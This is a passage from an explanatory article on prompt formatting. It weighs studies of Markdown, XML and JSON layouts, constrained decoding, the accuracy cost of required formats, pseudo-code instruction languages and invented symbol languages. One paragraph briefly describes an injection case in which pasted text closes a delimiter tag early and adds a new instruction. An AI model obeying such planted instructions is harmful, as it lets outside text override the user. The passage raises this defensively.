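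With 40 rules, Gemini's compliance was 18.1 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines. No other model's compliance changed by even one point. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. The prose layout had apparently triggered a fault in how Gemini separated its reasoning from its answer. A developer using that model would still want to know about the fault, but it is weak evidence against writing rules as prose.

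### Long documents and coding problems

In a second experiment, Eliav tested how well the same models could find facts in a long document. A program generated an encyclopaedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The content was the same in all four formats, and the models received between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it.

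Up to 64,000 tokens, the format made no difference, and every model answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, the longest version Claude Haiku received, its recall fell to 38.3 per cent in plain lines, compared with 81.7 per cent in Markdown and 86.7 per cent in both prose and the table. Length cannot explain the gap, because the plain version was the shortest of the four and the table was 37 per cent longer.

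At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored best with plain lines, at 86.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for both Markdown and prose. Three quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown were statements that it had too little information, so the formats may have differed partly in how often the model declined to answer. These percentages each come from only 20 questions, asked three times. The 48-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 20-point gap amounts to about four questions.

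The results count against a general preference for Markdown, but they don't test Anthropic's advice on tags because Eliav left XML and JSON out of both experiments.

Markup could plausibly help with coding, since models are trained on so much of it alongside code. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) rewrote the 164 HumanEval problems as JSON, Markdown and YAML without changing the wording of the tasks. They also had a small model from Mistral AI reword the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o attempted each problem ten times in each version, for a total of 8,200 attempts.

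| Version of the problems | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 89.0% |
| Original | 88.6% |
| YAML | 87.3% |
| Reworded by a model | 74.8% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from the original. The rewording, which was meant to help, lowered the score by nearly 14 points, perhaps because some of the new descriptions no longer matched the tests.

Converting the problems to JSON or YAML made GPT-4o's ten programs for each problem slightly more alike. On a scale of textual overlap from 0 to 1, the programs averaged 0.84 with JSON and about 0.8 with the original text. But the original problems are untidy, with missing sections and misspelled labels such as "for examble", and the conversion gave every problem the same labelled fields. Thureck and colleagues did not test a tidy plain-text version, which might have done as well.

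### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Markup in an answer serves a different purpose from markup in a prompt, because another program often has to read the answer. A developer can ask for JSON, perhaps with a schema that describes the fields the answer must contain. The request is only more text, and the model may still leave out a bracket or a field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the errors that remain "even with careful prompting".

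Constrained decoding removes such errors by restricting the choice of tokens. At each step, software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the required format. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1:

p′(t) = p(t) / (total probability of all permitted tokens), if t is permitted

p′(t) = 0, otherwise

Suppose a JSON answer has to begin with a curly brace, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.7 and the brace 0.3. Without constrained decoding, seven in ten replies would start with "The", but with it every reply starts with the brace. Anthropic says its guarantee of valid JSON relies on constrained decoding, and OpenAI advises developers to take schemas out of the prompt where possible and use its equivalent feature instead. Software enforces this limit, even though a developer may describe it as "telling the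 model to use JSON".

The restriction can distort the answer, because the software checks only the next token. For example, the permitted answers might be "New York" and "Paris", while the unconstrained model starts with "New" 60 per cent of the time and nearly always continues with "Delhi". Without the constraint, it would answer "New York" 6 per cent of the time and "Paris" 40 per cent, so "Paris" would make up 87 per cent of its valid answers. With the constraint, the model can still start with "New" but can then continue only with "York", so "New York" appears in 60 per cent of replies.

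### Whether a required format costs accuracy

Anthropic's *Claude Developer Platform の構造化出力* (2025), a Japanese announcement of the feature, promises guaranteed structure with no effect on the model's performance. Earlier evidence gave reason to doubt the claim about performance. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.6 per cent on school mathematics in ordinary text and 49.3 per cent in JSON. It still averaged 73.9 per cent in YAML, so the use of a structured format does not fully explain the lower score in JSON.

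Many researchers attributed the loss in accuracy from structured formats to the distortion caused by constrained decoding, and tried to correct it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this explanation in *The Format Tax*. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles under three conditions: a free answer, a request for a format, and the same request with constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. When the scoring program could not read a structured answer, they recovered it by other methods, so most of the measured loss should come from wrong answers rather than unreadable ones.

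The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from a free answer, with the models' optional reasoning switched off. The first six models have openly available weights, and the last four are closed.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
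| SmolLM3-3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the six open models, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format. In a direct comparison, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement also raised the share of valid answers from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, and many developers would gladly accept a 1.6-point loss for that gain.

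Lee and colleagues connect the loss with changes in reply length caused by the format. Structured replies were usually shorter, and a right answer was most likely to turn wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or longer. Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat that answer recovered most of the loss. Switching on the reasoning phase also recovered most of it on the reasoning tasks.

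Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when they were only asked to use a format. Some improved on the logic puzzles, apparently because a field labelled "reasoning" led them to work through the clues in order. When software enforced the format, GPT-5.4-nano was the exception. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points in XML but rose slightly in JSON. The software guaranteed a valid XML answer field, but the model filled it with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

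### The prose control

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, disputes the conclusion that formats no longer reduce the performance of recent closed models. Fan argues that a format takes up some of a model's capacity, and that strong models seem unaffected only because researchers test them on problems that are easy for them.

Fan's most useful contribution is a control for the length and content of the instructions. A typical comparison sets a short request to think step by step against a long JSON schema. Fan's schema ran to 1,774 characters and demanded a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach, verified steps and a final answer. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the JSON or all that extra work. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for the same contents in ordinary prose. The total change then splits into two parts:

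JSON − short request = (detailed prose − short request) + (JSON − detailed prose)

The first part measures the effect of the extra demands, and the second comes closer to measuring the effect of the format itself. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short request | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
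| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points to the extra demands and another 19 to the JSON format. Haiku appeared to lose even more, but most of its format penalty came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off nearly half of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0 per cent in JSON, above its score for detailed prose at the lower limit. GPT-4o-mini's replies had not reached the limit, and raising it barely helped.

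The size of the schema affected scores too. With a light schema that had one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 58.3, about the same as or better than with the short request in that batch of runs. When the schema had room only for the answer and none for reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3 to 17.0 per cent.

The evidence that formatting doesn't lower Sonnet's scores is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated a test with the heavy schema, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 per cent instead of 93. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, because scores in the other conditions held steady. That may be right, but a real format penalty would also lower scores only with the heavy schema.

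### The strongest models

Fan tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 96.2 per cent with the short request and 91.0 per cent with JSON, a loss of 5.3 points. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time. On graduate-level science questions the loss was 4.0 points, also within the range of chance. Pooling the two sets gave a significant result, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the data, and the result was no longer significant when a third, much harder set was added.

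Fan reports no prose control for Opus, so the 5.3-point gap includes any loss caused by the longer instructions. For Haiku, the longer instructions alone lowered the score by 8 points. When Opus reasoned before answering, the gap on AIME shrank to 2.3 points, or three problems.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 60 per cent of Lee and colleagues' science questions right in free text, yet it scored no lower when they asked for JSON, so the claim that earlier tests were too easy doesn't fit all of their results either. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since Lee and colleagues used a simple schema with fields for reasoning and an answer, and Haiku also did well in Fan's test when the schema was light.

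These results make it plausible, but don't establish, that a strong closed model does slightly worse on very hard problems when it has to fill in an elaborate schema without reasoning first. This should matter less for the newest models, since Anthropic lists thinking as always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. But its prompting guide for Claude Sonnet 5.5 still lists JSON output on reasoning tasks as a topic, which suggests that the problem remains for some models.

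### When markup is worth using

Tags are worth using when a prompt mixes instructions with pasted material, or contains several documents that the writer needs to refer to separately. They are supported more by clarity and the developers' advice than by measured gains, but they add only a few tokens. A prompt with one short rule doesn't need them because it has nothing to separate. Headings may help people maintain a long list of rules, but Eliav's results give no reason to expect better compliance. Eliav suggests splitting a list of more than about 40 rules across several steps or adding a separate check, though this is also untested.

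When a program will read the answer, enforcing the format is safer than requesting it in the prompt. A light schema should have a reasoning field before the answer field, unless the model reasons separately. When a weaker model is given hard problems, a second call that only reformats the finished answer is probably worth making.

When nothing enforces the markup a model writes, it can fail to mark boundaries correctly. Markdown can use the same row of three backticks to open and close a fenced code block, so if a model wraps its whole reply in one block and puts a code example inside, the end of the example can close the outer block too early. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) collected about 37,600 replies from nine models on tasks of this kind. In the main part of the test, 38 per cent of replies had the right content but faulty fences. Many of the prompts were designed to provoke the fault,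 and the strict count includes some fences that would display correctly. JSON did much better, probably because its opening and closing braces are different characters.

Opening and closing XML tags also differ from each other, but the person who writes the tags does not always control the text between them. If the lawyer's pasted contract contains `</contract>` followed by a new instruction, the prompt has two possible endings for the contract, and the model may treat the wrong one as real. The tags can't keep such strings out, but software can remove them before it builds the prompt.

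## Pseudo-code instructions

Tags and headings separate the parts of a prompt but leave the instructions in ordinary sentences. Some prompt writers write the instructions like a computer program, with named variables, IF lines and loops. They call this pseudo-code because they don't expect a computer to run it. It can include conditions that no ordinary program could check, such as "if the customer sounds angry".

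There are good reasons to expect pseudo-code to help. It puts the steps in order, and its indentation or brackets show which steps depend on which condition. A variable name keeps the same meaning throughout, whereas "it" or "the last one" may refer to several things. Models have also learned from a lot of code, so they should recognise these conventions.

### One instruction in prose and in pseudo-code

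Suppose a shop wants a model to pick out orders that need a phone call. In prose, the instruction might be: "Go through the orders and list any that are over $100 and unpaid or urgent. Stop at three." In pseudo-code it could be:

```
listed = 0
for each order in orders:
    if order.total > 100 and (order.unpaid or order.urgent):
        list order.name
        listed = listed + 1
    if listed == 3:
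        stop
```

The shop has seven orders.

| Order | Total | Unpaid | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | yes | no |
| B | $80 | no | yes |
| C | $150 | no | no |
| D | $200 | no | yes |
| E | $90 | yes | no |
| F | $300 | yes | no |
| G | $110 | yes | no |

The only correct result of the pseudo-code is A, D and F, but the prose allows several. If "over $100" applies only to unpaid orders, B qualifies because it is urgent, and the list becomes A, B and D. "Stop at three" could also mean stopping after looking at three orders, which would leave out D and F. The brackets and the variable `listed` remove both ambiguities, but so would a more careful sentence: "List orders over $100 that are also either unpaid or urgent, and stop once you have listed three."

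A model can make mistakes even when the instruction is clear. A computer running this program would store `listed` in memory, test every order and stop after F. The model only predicts text that would plausibly follow the instruction. It may include B because B is urgent, in effect skipping half of the condition. It may also continue to G, which meets the condition, because no software tracks the count. Writing down the value of `listed` after each order should make a miscount less likely, since the model can then refer back to the number, although it also produces each number by prediction.

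A mistake becomes more likely as a loop gets longer, just as it does with a longer list of rules. If a model had an independent 99 per cent chance of handling each order correctly, it would handle six orders without a mistake in 94 per cent of runs, but 200 orders in about 13 per cent.

### Executing a program and imitating one

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured how much this difference matters. They used 40 kinds of task with checkable answers, including arithmetic, sorting and problems about networks. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, under three conditions:

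| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in prose, with code forbidden | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works out its result in text | 17.4% |
| A computer runs that same program | 48.8% |

Writing code instead of prose made no measurable difference, whereas running the code added 31.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of writing code ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.6, narrow enough to rule out a useful benefit in this setting.

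In 33.1 per cent of cases, running the program on a computer gave the right answer while the model's imitation of running it gave a wrong one. The reverse happened in 1.6 per cent. When a program produced the right answer on a computer, the model that had written it reached that answer by imitation only about a third of the time.

The problems were hard, and the gap grew as they got harder. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and today's strongest models would presumably make fewer mistakes. The models wrote their own programs, so the experiment doesn't directly test pseudo-code supplied by a user. But if a user pastes pseudo-code into a prompt and nothing runs it, the model can only imitate running it.

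Tong and colleagues also give a formal argument that code should do no worse than prose. They treat each piece of reasoning as a core that determines the answer plus surface details that don't, such as variable names or phrasing. They assume that prose has all the surface variation of code and some more:

U(prose) = U(code) + η

Here η is the extra variation, which averages zero and carries no information about the answer. If a simple linear predictor gives the surface details a weight v, its expected squared error in the one-dimensional case is higher for prose by v² × (average of η²), which cannot be negative. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that η carries no information about the answer, which rules out prose containing a helpful detail that the code lacks. The benefit of pseudo-code could also be zero, which is roughly what the experiment found.

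Developers can combine the two approaches. In *Chain of Code*, an earlier method, the model writes a program, software runs the lines it can, and the model supplies results for the rest. For example, software can add up a list, but the model has to judge whether a city is landlocked.

### The 2023 experiment

Much of the enthusiasm for pseudo-code prompts comes from *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (2023), in which Mishra, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks by hand in the style of Python. They tested four models on 1,000 examples of each task: two sizes of BLOOM, trained on a mixture of languages and code, and two of CodeGen, which had extra training on Python. None of the four had been instruction-tuned.

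The prompts looked like Python but could not run. In a sentiment task, the main step returned "positive" if `sentiment_is_positive(sentence)` was true, but no code defined that function. The model had to judge the sentence itself, using the function's name as a guide.

Scores in the table range from 0 to 100. The classification scores are weighted F1, which combines the share of each category's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. The question-answering scores measure how much the model's text overlaps with a reference answer.

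| Model | Classification, prose | Classification, pseudo-code | Questions, prose | Questions, pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 23.9 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| CodeGen 6B | 21.5 | 37.5 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| BLOOM 3B | 21.4 | 28.8 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| BLOOM 7B | 20.3 | 28.5 | 15.6 | 15.0 |

Pseudo-code raised the classification scores by 7 to 16 points, but it slightly lowered BLOOM's scores on questions. The paper also reports an often-quoted improvement of 12 to 38 per cent across all tasks. That figure is a relative change in text overlap, equal to 3 to 10 points on the same scale.

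These gains started from a very low base. A program that always named the most common category would have scored 36.2 on classification, and only CodeGen 6B with pseudo-code beat it. Some of the improvement may have come from getting the models to answer at all. The example prompt ends with a call to the function, laid out as in an interactive Python session, where the next line is normally the result. A base model given this prompt will tend to predict a short result, whereas after a prose instruction it may continue the prose.

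When Mishra and colleagues removed the comments and the written description inside each function, CodeGen 6B's classification score fell by 2.7 points and BLOOM 7B's by 3.8. Adding the same text to the prose prompts raised the models' scores by 3.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. Extra explanation therefore accounts for part of the gain, but for CodeGen 6B, pseudo-code without comments still scored 13 points higher than the original prose.

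To test the effect of names, the researchers replaced the instructions with two solved examples written as function calls. Using a descriptive function name instead of the generic `func` raised scores by 4 to 5 points in three of the four models and made little difference in CodeGen 2B. With the generic name, scores still ranged from 16.8 to 24.4. Two plain-text examples, also without instructions, scored only 0.1 to 3.1, so the models probably seldom produced a valid category. The code layout affected these models' output, at least as a cue for what kind of text should come next. But the researchers never tested the full pseudo-code with meaningless names, so we can't tell from their results how much of its benefit came from the loops and conditions.

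### Follow-up work in 2024

*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) moved on to chat models, including GPT-3.5, and to questions whose answers depend on conditions. Code prompts beat text prompts in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 8.5 points, and lost in the other four by an average of 4.2, for an overall average gain of about 5 points. Converting the prompts to code added no new information, so these results are better evidence than the 2023 ones that the code form itself helps. The advantage was most consistent on the two datasets that required the most reasoning.

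Chae and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Think-and-Execute in *Language Models as Compilers*. The model first writes pseudo-code for a whole type of task, such as completing sequences of brackets. For each problem, it then adapts the pseudo-code and simulates running it, but no computer executes it. In their tests, Think-and-Execute did better than both ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a method that writes and runs a separate program for each problem. Pseudo-code also worked better as guidance than prose.

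This seems to conflict with the later finding by Tong and colleagues that imitated code was no better than prose. The results may differ because Think-and-Execute makes one plan for the whole task, while Tong's models wrote a new program each time. The choice of models may also matter.

### Training models to write pseudo-code

In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefits of pseudo-code without making users write it. They took a large public collection of instructions and answers and had another model, Mixtral, restate most of the instructions in pseudo-code. For tasks with checkable answers, they tested whether Mixtral could get the right answer from the pseudo-code alone. If it did worse than with the original prose, they had the pseudo-code repaired.

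They then trained two versions of each of six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version learned to answer a prose instruction directly, while the other learned to write the instruction out as pseudo-code, between special labels, before answering. They also tested the base models without this training, using a prompt that showed one worked example of writing pseudo-code before answering.

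Five of their twelve benchmarks measure instruction following. The table gives a simple average of those five scores, out of 100.

| Model | Untrained, shown one example | Trained to answer directly | Trained to write pseudo-code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 32.2 | 38.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 29.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.8 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| Granite 8B Code | 24.4 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
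| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 37.0 | 40.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 35.4 | 30.4 | 37.0 |

Training with pseudo-code raised the average score of all six models by 3 to 7 points. Each model improved on instructions with conditions nested three or more levels deep, though the best scored only 41 per cent on those. Results on single conditions were mixed, and Llama and Granite Code did worse than their directly trained versions.

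Both Granite models also scored lower on FollowBench, one of the instruction-following tests, and Qwen fell from 81 to 52 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. But all six models improved by at least 14 points on school mathematics. Granite 3.1 had the largest overall gain, 30 points across the twelve benchmarks, though this probably overstates the benefit. The directly trained version used for comparison scored 16 per cent on ARC's science questions, where guessing would give about 25, so parse failures probably lowered its score.

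The comparison also lacks a version trained to restate the instruction in prose before answering. Any restatement gives the model a chance to set out what the task requires, so the gain might not depend on code. A small follow-up with only 20 examples per task suggests that the content of the pseudo-code affected the answers, though. Each of the six trained models had a higher average score when the researchers replaced its own pseudo-code with pseudo-code written by people.

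These experiments don't show that an ordinary model will obey a user's pseudo-code. The users wrote prose, and the models had been trained on many thousands of examples to turn it into pseudo-code. The models had also learned the labels that mark where the pseudo-code starts and ends. A model without that training may understand an IF line from programs it has seen, but it hasn't learned to write pseudo-code before it answers. The untrained models in the table mostly did worse than both trained versions, but this is weak evidence against pseudo-code prompting itself, because they had no instruction tuning of any kind.

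### SudoLang

The programmer Eric Elliott designed SudoLang, a pseudo-code language for prompts, in 2023. In *SudoLang*, Elliott (2023) describes asking GPT-4 to invent a language for prompting itself and then refining the result in conversation. The language borrows conditions, loops and functions from ordinary programming. A typical line is `status = if (age >= 18) "adult" else "minor"`. Users can add settings to a command, as in `explain(historyOfFrance):length=short`, and can name a function without defining it, leaving the model to infer what the function should do.

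The language also has constraints, which are rules written in natural language or code. According to its specification, published with the *SudoLang VSCode Support Extension*, a constraint "must always be satisfied", and a "constraint solver" continuously enforces it. A constraint solver is normally software that searches for values that meet the rules, but SudoLang's is a few more lines of prompt. Its interpreter, normally the software that runs a program, is an instruction that begins "Let's roleplay" and tells the model to act as one. A SudoLang constraint therefore has no more force than any other rule in the prompt.

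In *Unlocking the Power of AI Driven Development with SudoLang*, Elliott (2024) claims that code-like text makes a model think more carefully and keep better track of changing values. The supporting evidence is the 12 to 38 per cent improvement that Mishra and colleagues found when they tested Python-style prompts on small base models, not SudoLang on chat models. Elliott also reports that an arrow shortened one instruction from 17 tokens to 8 on GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the model follows the shorter version as well.

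Elliott's main demonstration is a program that teaches a subject by asking questions. It loops over topics and over questions, and branches on whether an answer is right or wrong. Elliott reports that GPT-3.5 followed the program poorly, while GPT-4 worked "shockingly well", and presents the session as correct execution of complex flow control.

The published transcript doesn't quite match the program. After a correct answer, the program should display a running score, such as "1 / 5", but GPT-4 confirmed that the answer was correct and went straight to the next question. It also repeated the topic heading, which the program displays only once per topic. The lesson still made sense, and a student would hardly mind. But GPT-4 made these mistakes because it was imitating the program rather than running it, and skipping a line would matter if that line recorded a payment.

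Elliott does not compare a SudoLang prompt with a prose prompt that has the same content, and there appears to be no published controlled test of the language. SudoLang may still be worth using to help people organise long prompts. Its style guide recommends natural language wherever possible and only as much code as the flow of the program requires.

Programmers who need a step to happen every time can put it in software. *SudoLang Syntax*, a short guide for coding agents, includes an example that assigns deterministic logic to a compiled command-line tool and leaves decisions that require judgment to the model. Convo-Lang goes further by using a separate program to interpret the language, and the model never receives its syntax, as a forum post titled *Convo* explains. Software can enforce an IF line in such a language because it evaluates the condition itself.

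### Tests on current models

Few controlled tests of pseudo-code instructions cover models from 2025 or 2026. The experiment by Tong and colleagues is the most careful, but it tested calculations rather than rules about behaviour, and its models were not the strongest of their time. It does not directly show whether `IF action == delete_file THEN refuse` works better than the equivalent sentence.

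The other evidence is thin, including that for a newer language, PromptMN. *PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) defines 48 named marks, mostly keywords with a percent sign, such as `%goal`, `%if` and `%mustnot`. The prompts in the demonstrations included the full specification, so the models did not have to guess what the marks meant. One prompt used a loop to print a greeting three times. Another contained a program to check whether a number is prime, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all correctly returned "true" for 23.

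Dovdon acknowledges that nobody has yet compared PromptMN with plain prompts in a controlled benchmark. The prime-number test is also weak because any of these models could know that 23 is prime without following the program. A better test would use a program whose result differs from the familiar answer. The current program tries each possible divisor from 2 up to half the number. If a tester changed the starting divisor to 3 and asked about the number 4, the loop would never run and the program would return "true", although 4 is not prime. A model that answered "false" would be relying on its knowledge of primes instead of following the code.

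## Invented symbol languages

PromptMN's marks are mostly English words, so a model could guess what many of them mean without the specification. Other invented languages replace the words with mathematical signs, Chinese characters or shapes. Their designers mostly want instructions that are less ambiguous than ordinary sentences, and shorter prompts, since AI companies charge by the token.

A model can learn the meaning of such a symbol in three ways. The symbol may appear many times in ordinary training text, as "=" and "∩" do. The prompt may define it, with a sentence such as "⊕ means combine the two tasks". Or a developer may have trained the model on examples that use it. If none of these applies, the model has to guess, as it does with many of the glyphs that people exchange in online communities.

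### Familiar symbols without an explanation

*Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages* (Van Gassen, 2026) tested whether models can follow mathematical symbols that the prompt doesn't explain. The test language, MetaGlyph, uses ordinary words for categories such as "mammal" and six symbols for the rest of the instruction.

| Symbol | Intended instruction |
|---|---|
| ∈ | The item must belong to this category |
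| ¬ | The item must not belong to this category |
| ∩ | Both conditions apply |
| → | Turn the input into this output |
| ⇒ | If this is true, then do that |
| ∘ | Carry out these operations in order |

For example, the instruction to select mammals that are pets but not birds is written in MetaGlyph as `∈(mammal) ∩ ∈(pet) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select`.

| Animal | Mammal | Pet | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | yes | no |
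| Whale | yes | no | no |
| Goldfish | no | yes | no |
| Parrot | no | yes | yes |

The right answer is only the dog. Van Gassen found that models often read the conditions as a loose list or ignored the negation. A model that accepted any mammal or pet that was not a bird would return the dog, the whale and the goldfish. But a model that ignored `¬(bird)` would still return only the dog, because no mammal is a bird, so the example can't test whether a model applies the negation. A better test would be `∈(pet) ∩ ¬(bird)`, where the right answer is the dog and the goldfish, and a model that ignored the negation would add the parrot.

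MetaGlyph's grammar is also less familiar to models than its symbols. Mathematicians write A ∩ B for the things that belong to both sets A and B, but MetaGlyph puts ∩ between two conditions. Van Gassen suggests that models have not learned this use, so they might misinterpret a line even if they have learned every symbol in it.

Van Gassen wrote each instruction in three versions: long prose, MetaGlyph, and a placebo with the same layout in which ⊙, ⊗ and ⊕ replaced the meaningful symbols. The four families of task were selecting items from a list, extracting risks from technical reports, applying several conditions at once, and changing items according to if-then rules. Each of eight models received 50 to 200 examples per condition, and every prompt included an instruction to answer in JSON.

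The table shows what van Gassen calls operator fidelity, the percentage of cases in which a symbol had its intended effect.

| Model | ∈ | ∩ | ⇒ | → |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9 | 2.7 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
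| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 91.3 | 21.4 | no figure | 0.0 |

No symbol worked across all the models. The membership symbol did best, with a success rate of 91.3 per cent in GPT-5.2 Chat but only 26 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5. The intersection symbol never exceeded 21.4 per cent, and the plain arrow scored zero in all eight models. That zero is suspicious, since arrows are common in ordinary text. Part of the cause may be how the scoring program recognised success.

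The membership scores are hard to interpret too. Kimi K2 reached 100 per cent accuracy on the selection tasks with instructions in symbols, yet its membership fidelity was 36 per cent. Selection depends on ∈, so the fidelity score must include other tasks or measure something besides the choice of items. GPT-5.2 Chat's score comes only from selection tasks, where the program could read its replies. If Haiku's score covers harder tasks as well, comparing the two models' scores is unfair.

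### What the nonsense symbols can show

Van Gassen also counted how often two versions of an instruction led to identical output. In every model tested, the nonsense version never produced the same output as the prose version. Van Gassen concludes that models respond to what the symbols mean, not just to their mathematical look.

This argument is sound for one result. On selection tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same output for MetaGlyph as for prose 75 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the nonsense symbols. Qwen's 62 per cent on extraction is similar evidence. But across the 32 combinations of eight models and four families of task, the meaningful symbols produced the same output as prose more than 10 per cent of the time in only five, and never did in 16. Comparing them with nonsense symbols reveals little in the cases where both fail.

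Requiring identical output is also a very strict test. Kimi K2's selection accuracy was 100 per cent with symbols and 90.8 per cent with prose. If those figures count fully correct answers, both versions were right on 90.8 per cent of the problems, yet their outputs were identical on only 8 per cent. The comparison probably counted small differences, such as the order of the items or the names of the JSON fields, as disagreements. The nonsense version could have failed the test for the same reason while selecting the right animals, since the words "mammal", "pet" and "bird" were still in the prompt. Van Gassen gives no accuracy or fidelity figures for that version. One of its supposedly meaningless symbols, ⊕, also already means "one or the other but not both" in logic.

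Matching output from symbolic and prose prompts doesn't prove that a model understood the symbols. Llama's outputs for the two versions matched on 34 per cent of the if-then tasks, although neither arrow ever had its intended effect.

Parse failures or missing data also affect several scores. Van Gassen ran out of credit before GPT-5.2 Chat had finished the if-then tasks. On extraction and on combined conditions, the model often wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, which the scoring program could not read. The paper's text gives the model's share of readable selection replies as 99 per cent, but a note to the results table gives 18 per cent for the corresponding cell.

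Van Gassen suggests that small and very large models understand symbols better than medium-sized ones, a U-shaped pattern. The evidence for small models comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which produced valid JSON only 30 per cent of the time. The sizes of the three commercial models are not public. The pattern may be real, but eight uneven results are not enough to establish it.

### Whether symbols save tokens

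MetaGlyph reportedly cuts the number of tokens in an instruction by 62 to 81 per cent. Selection prompts fell from 215 to 41 tokens, and if-then prompts from 164 to 62. But van Gassen counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, which is not how a model's tokenizer works.

A symbolic prompt can be shorter than its English equivalent when counted in space-separated parts but longer when counted in tokens. Split at spaces, `∈(mammal) ∩ ∈(pet) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select` has seven parts, while "select mammals that are pets but not birds" has eight. If every word, bracket and symbol were one token, the symbolic line would have 16 tokens and the sentence would still have eight. Real tokenizers merge some brackets with their neighbours and split some rare symbols into several tokens, so the symbolic line's true count could be a little lower than 16 or much higher.

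The prose was also deliberately verbose. An eight-word sentence can express the conditions in the example, but the selection prompts averaged 215 words. Van Gassen did not test a short prose version, so much of the saving may have come from cutting unnecessary words, which a writer can do in English.

Other researchers compress the documents in a prompt instead of its instructions. *Telegraph English*, by Arbuzov, Bei and colleagues, rewrites text as short lines of fact with about 40 logical and relational symbols. A method called BabelTele goes further and produces dense text that people can't read. arxiviq's summary, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, reports that BabelTele shortened material by up to 72.1 per cent while preserving 99.5 per cent of the meaning, with no extra training for the model that read it. Unreadable text can therefore still carry information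 to a model, but compression results don't show whether a model obeys a rule more strictly when it is written that way.

### Defining a symbol in the prompt

When a symbol has no familiar meaning, the writer can define it in the prompt. White, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT*, call this "meta language creation" and give the template "When I say X, I mean Y". In their example, the user tells ChatGPT that "a→b" describes a graph with points a and b and a link between them. A longer form, "-[w:2, z:3]→", adds properties to the link, such as a weight. The user can then describe a large network much more briefly than in sentences.

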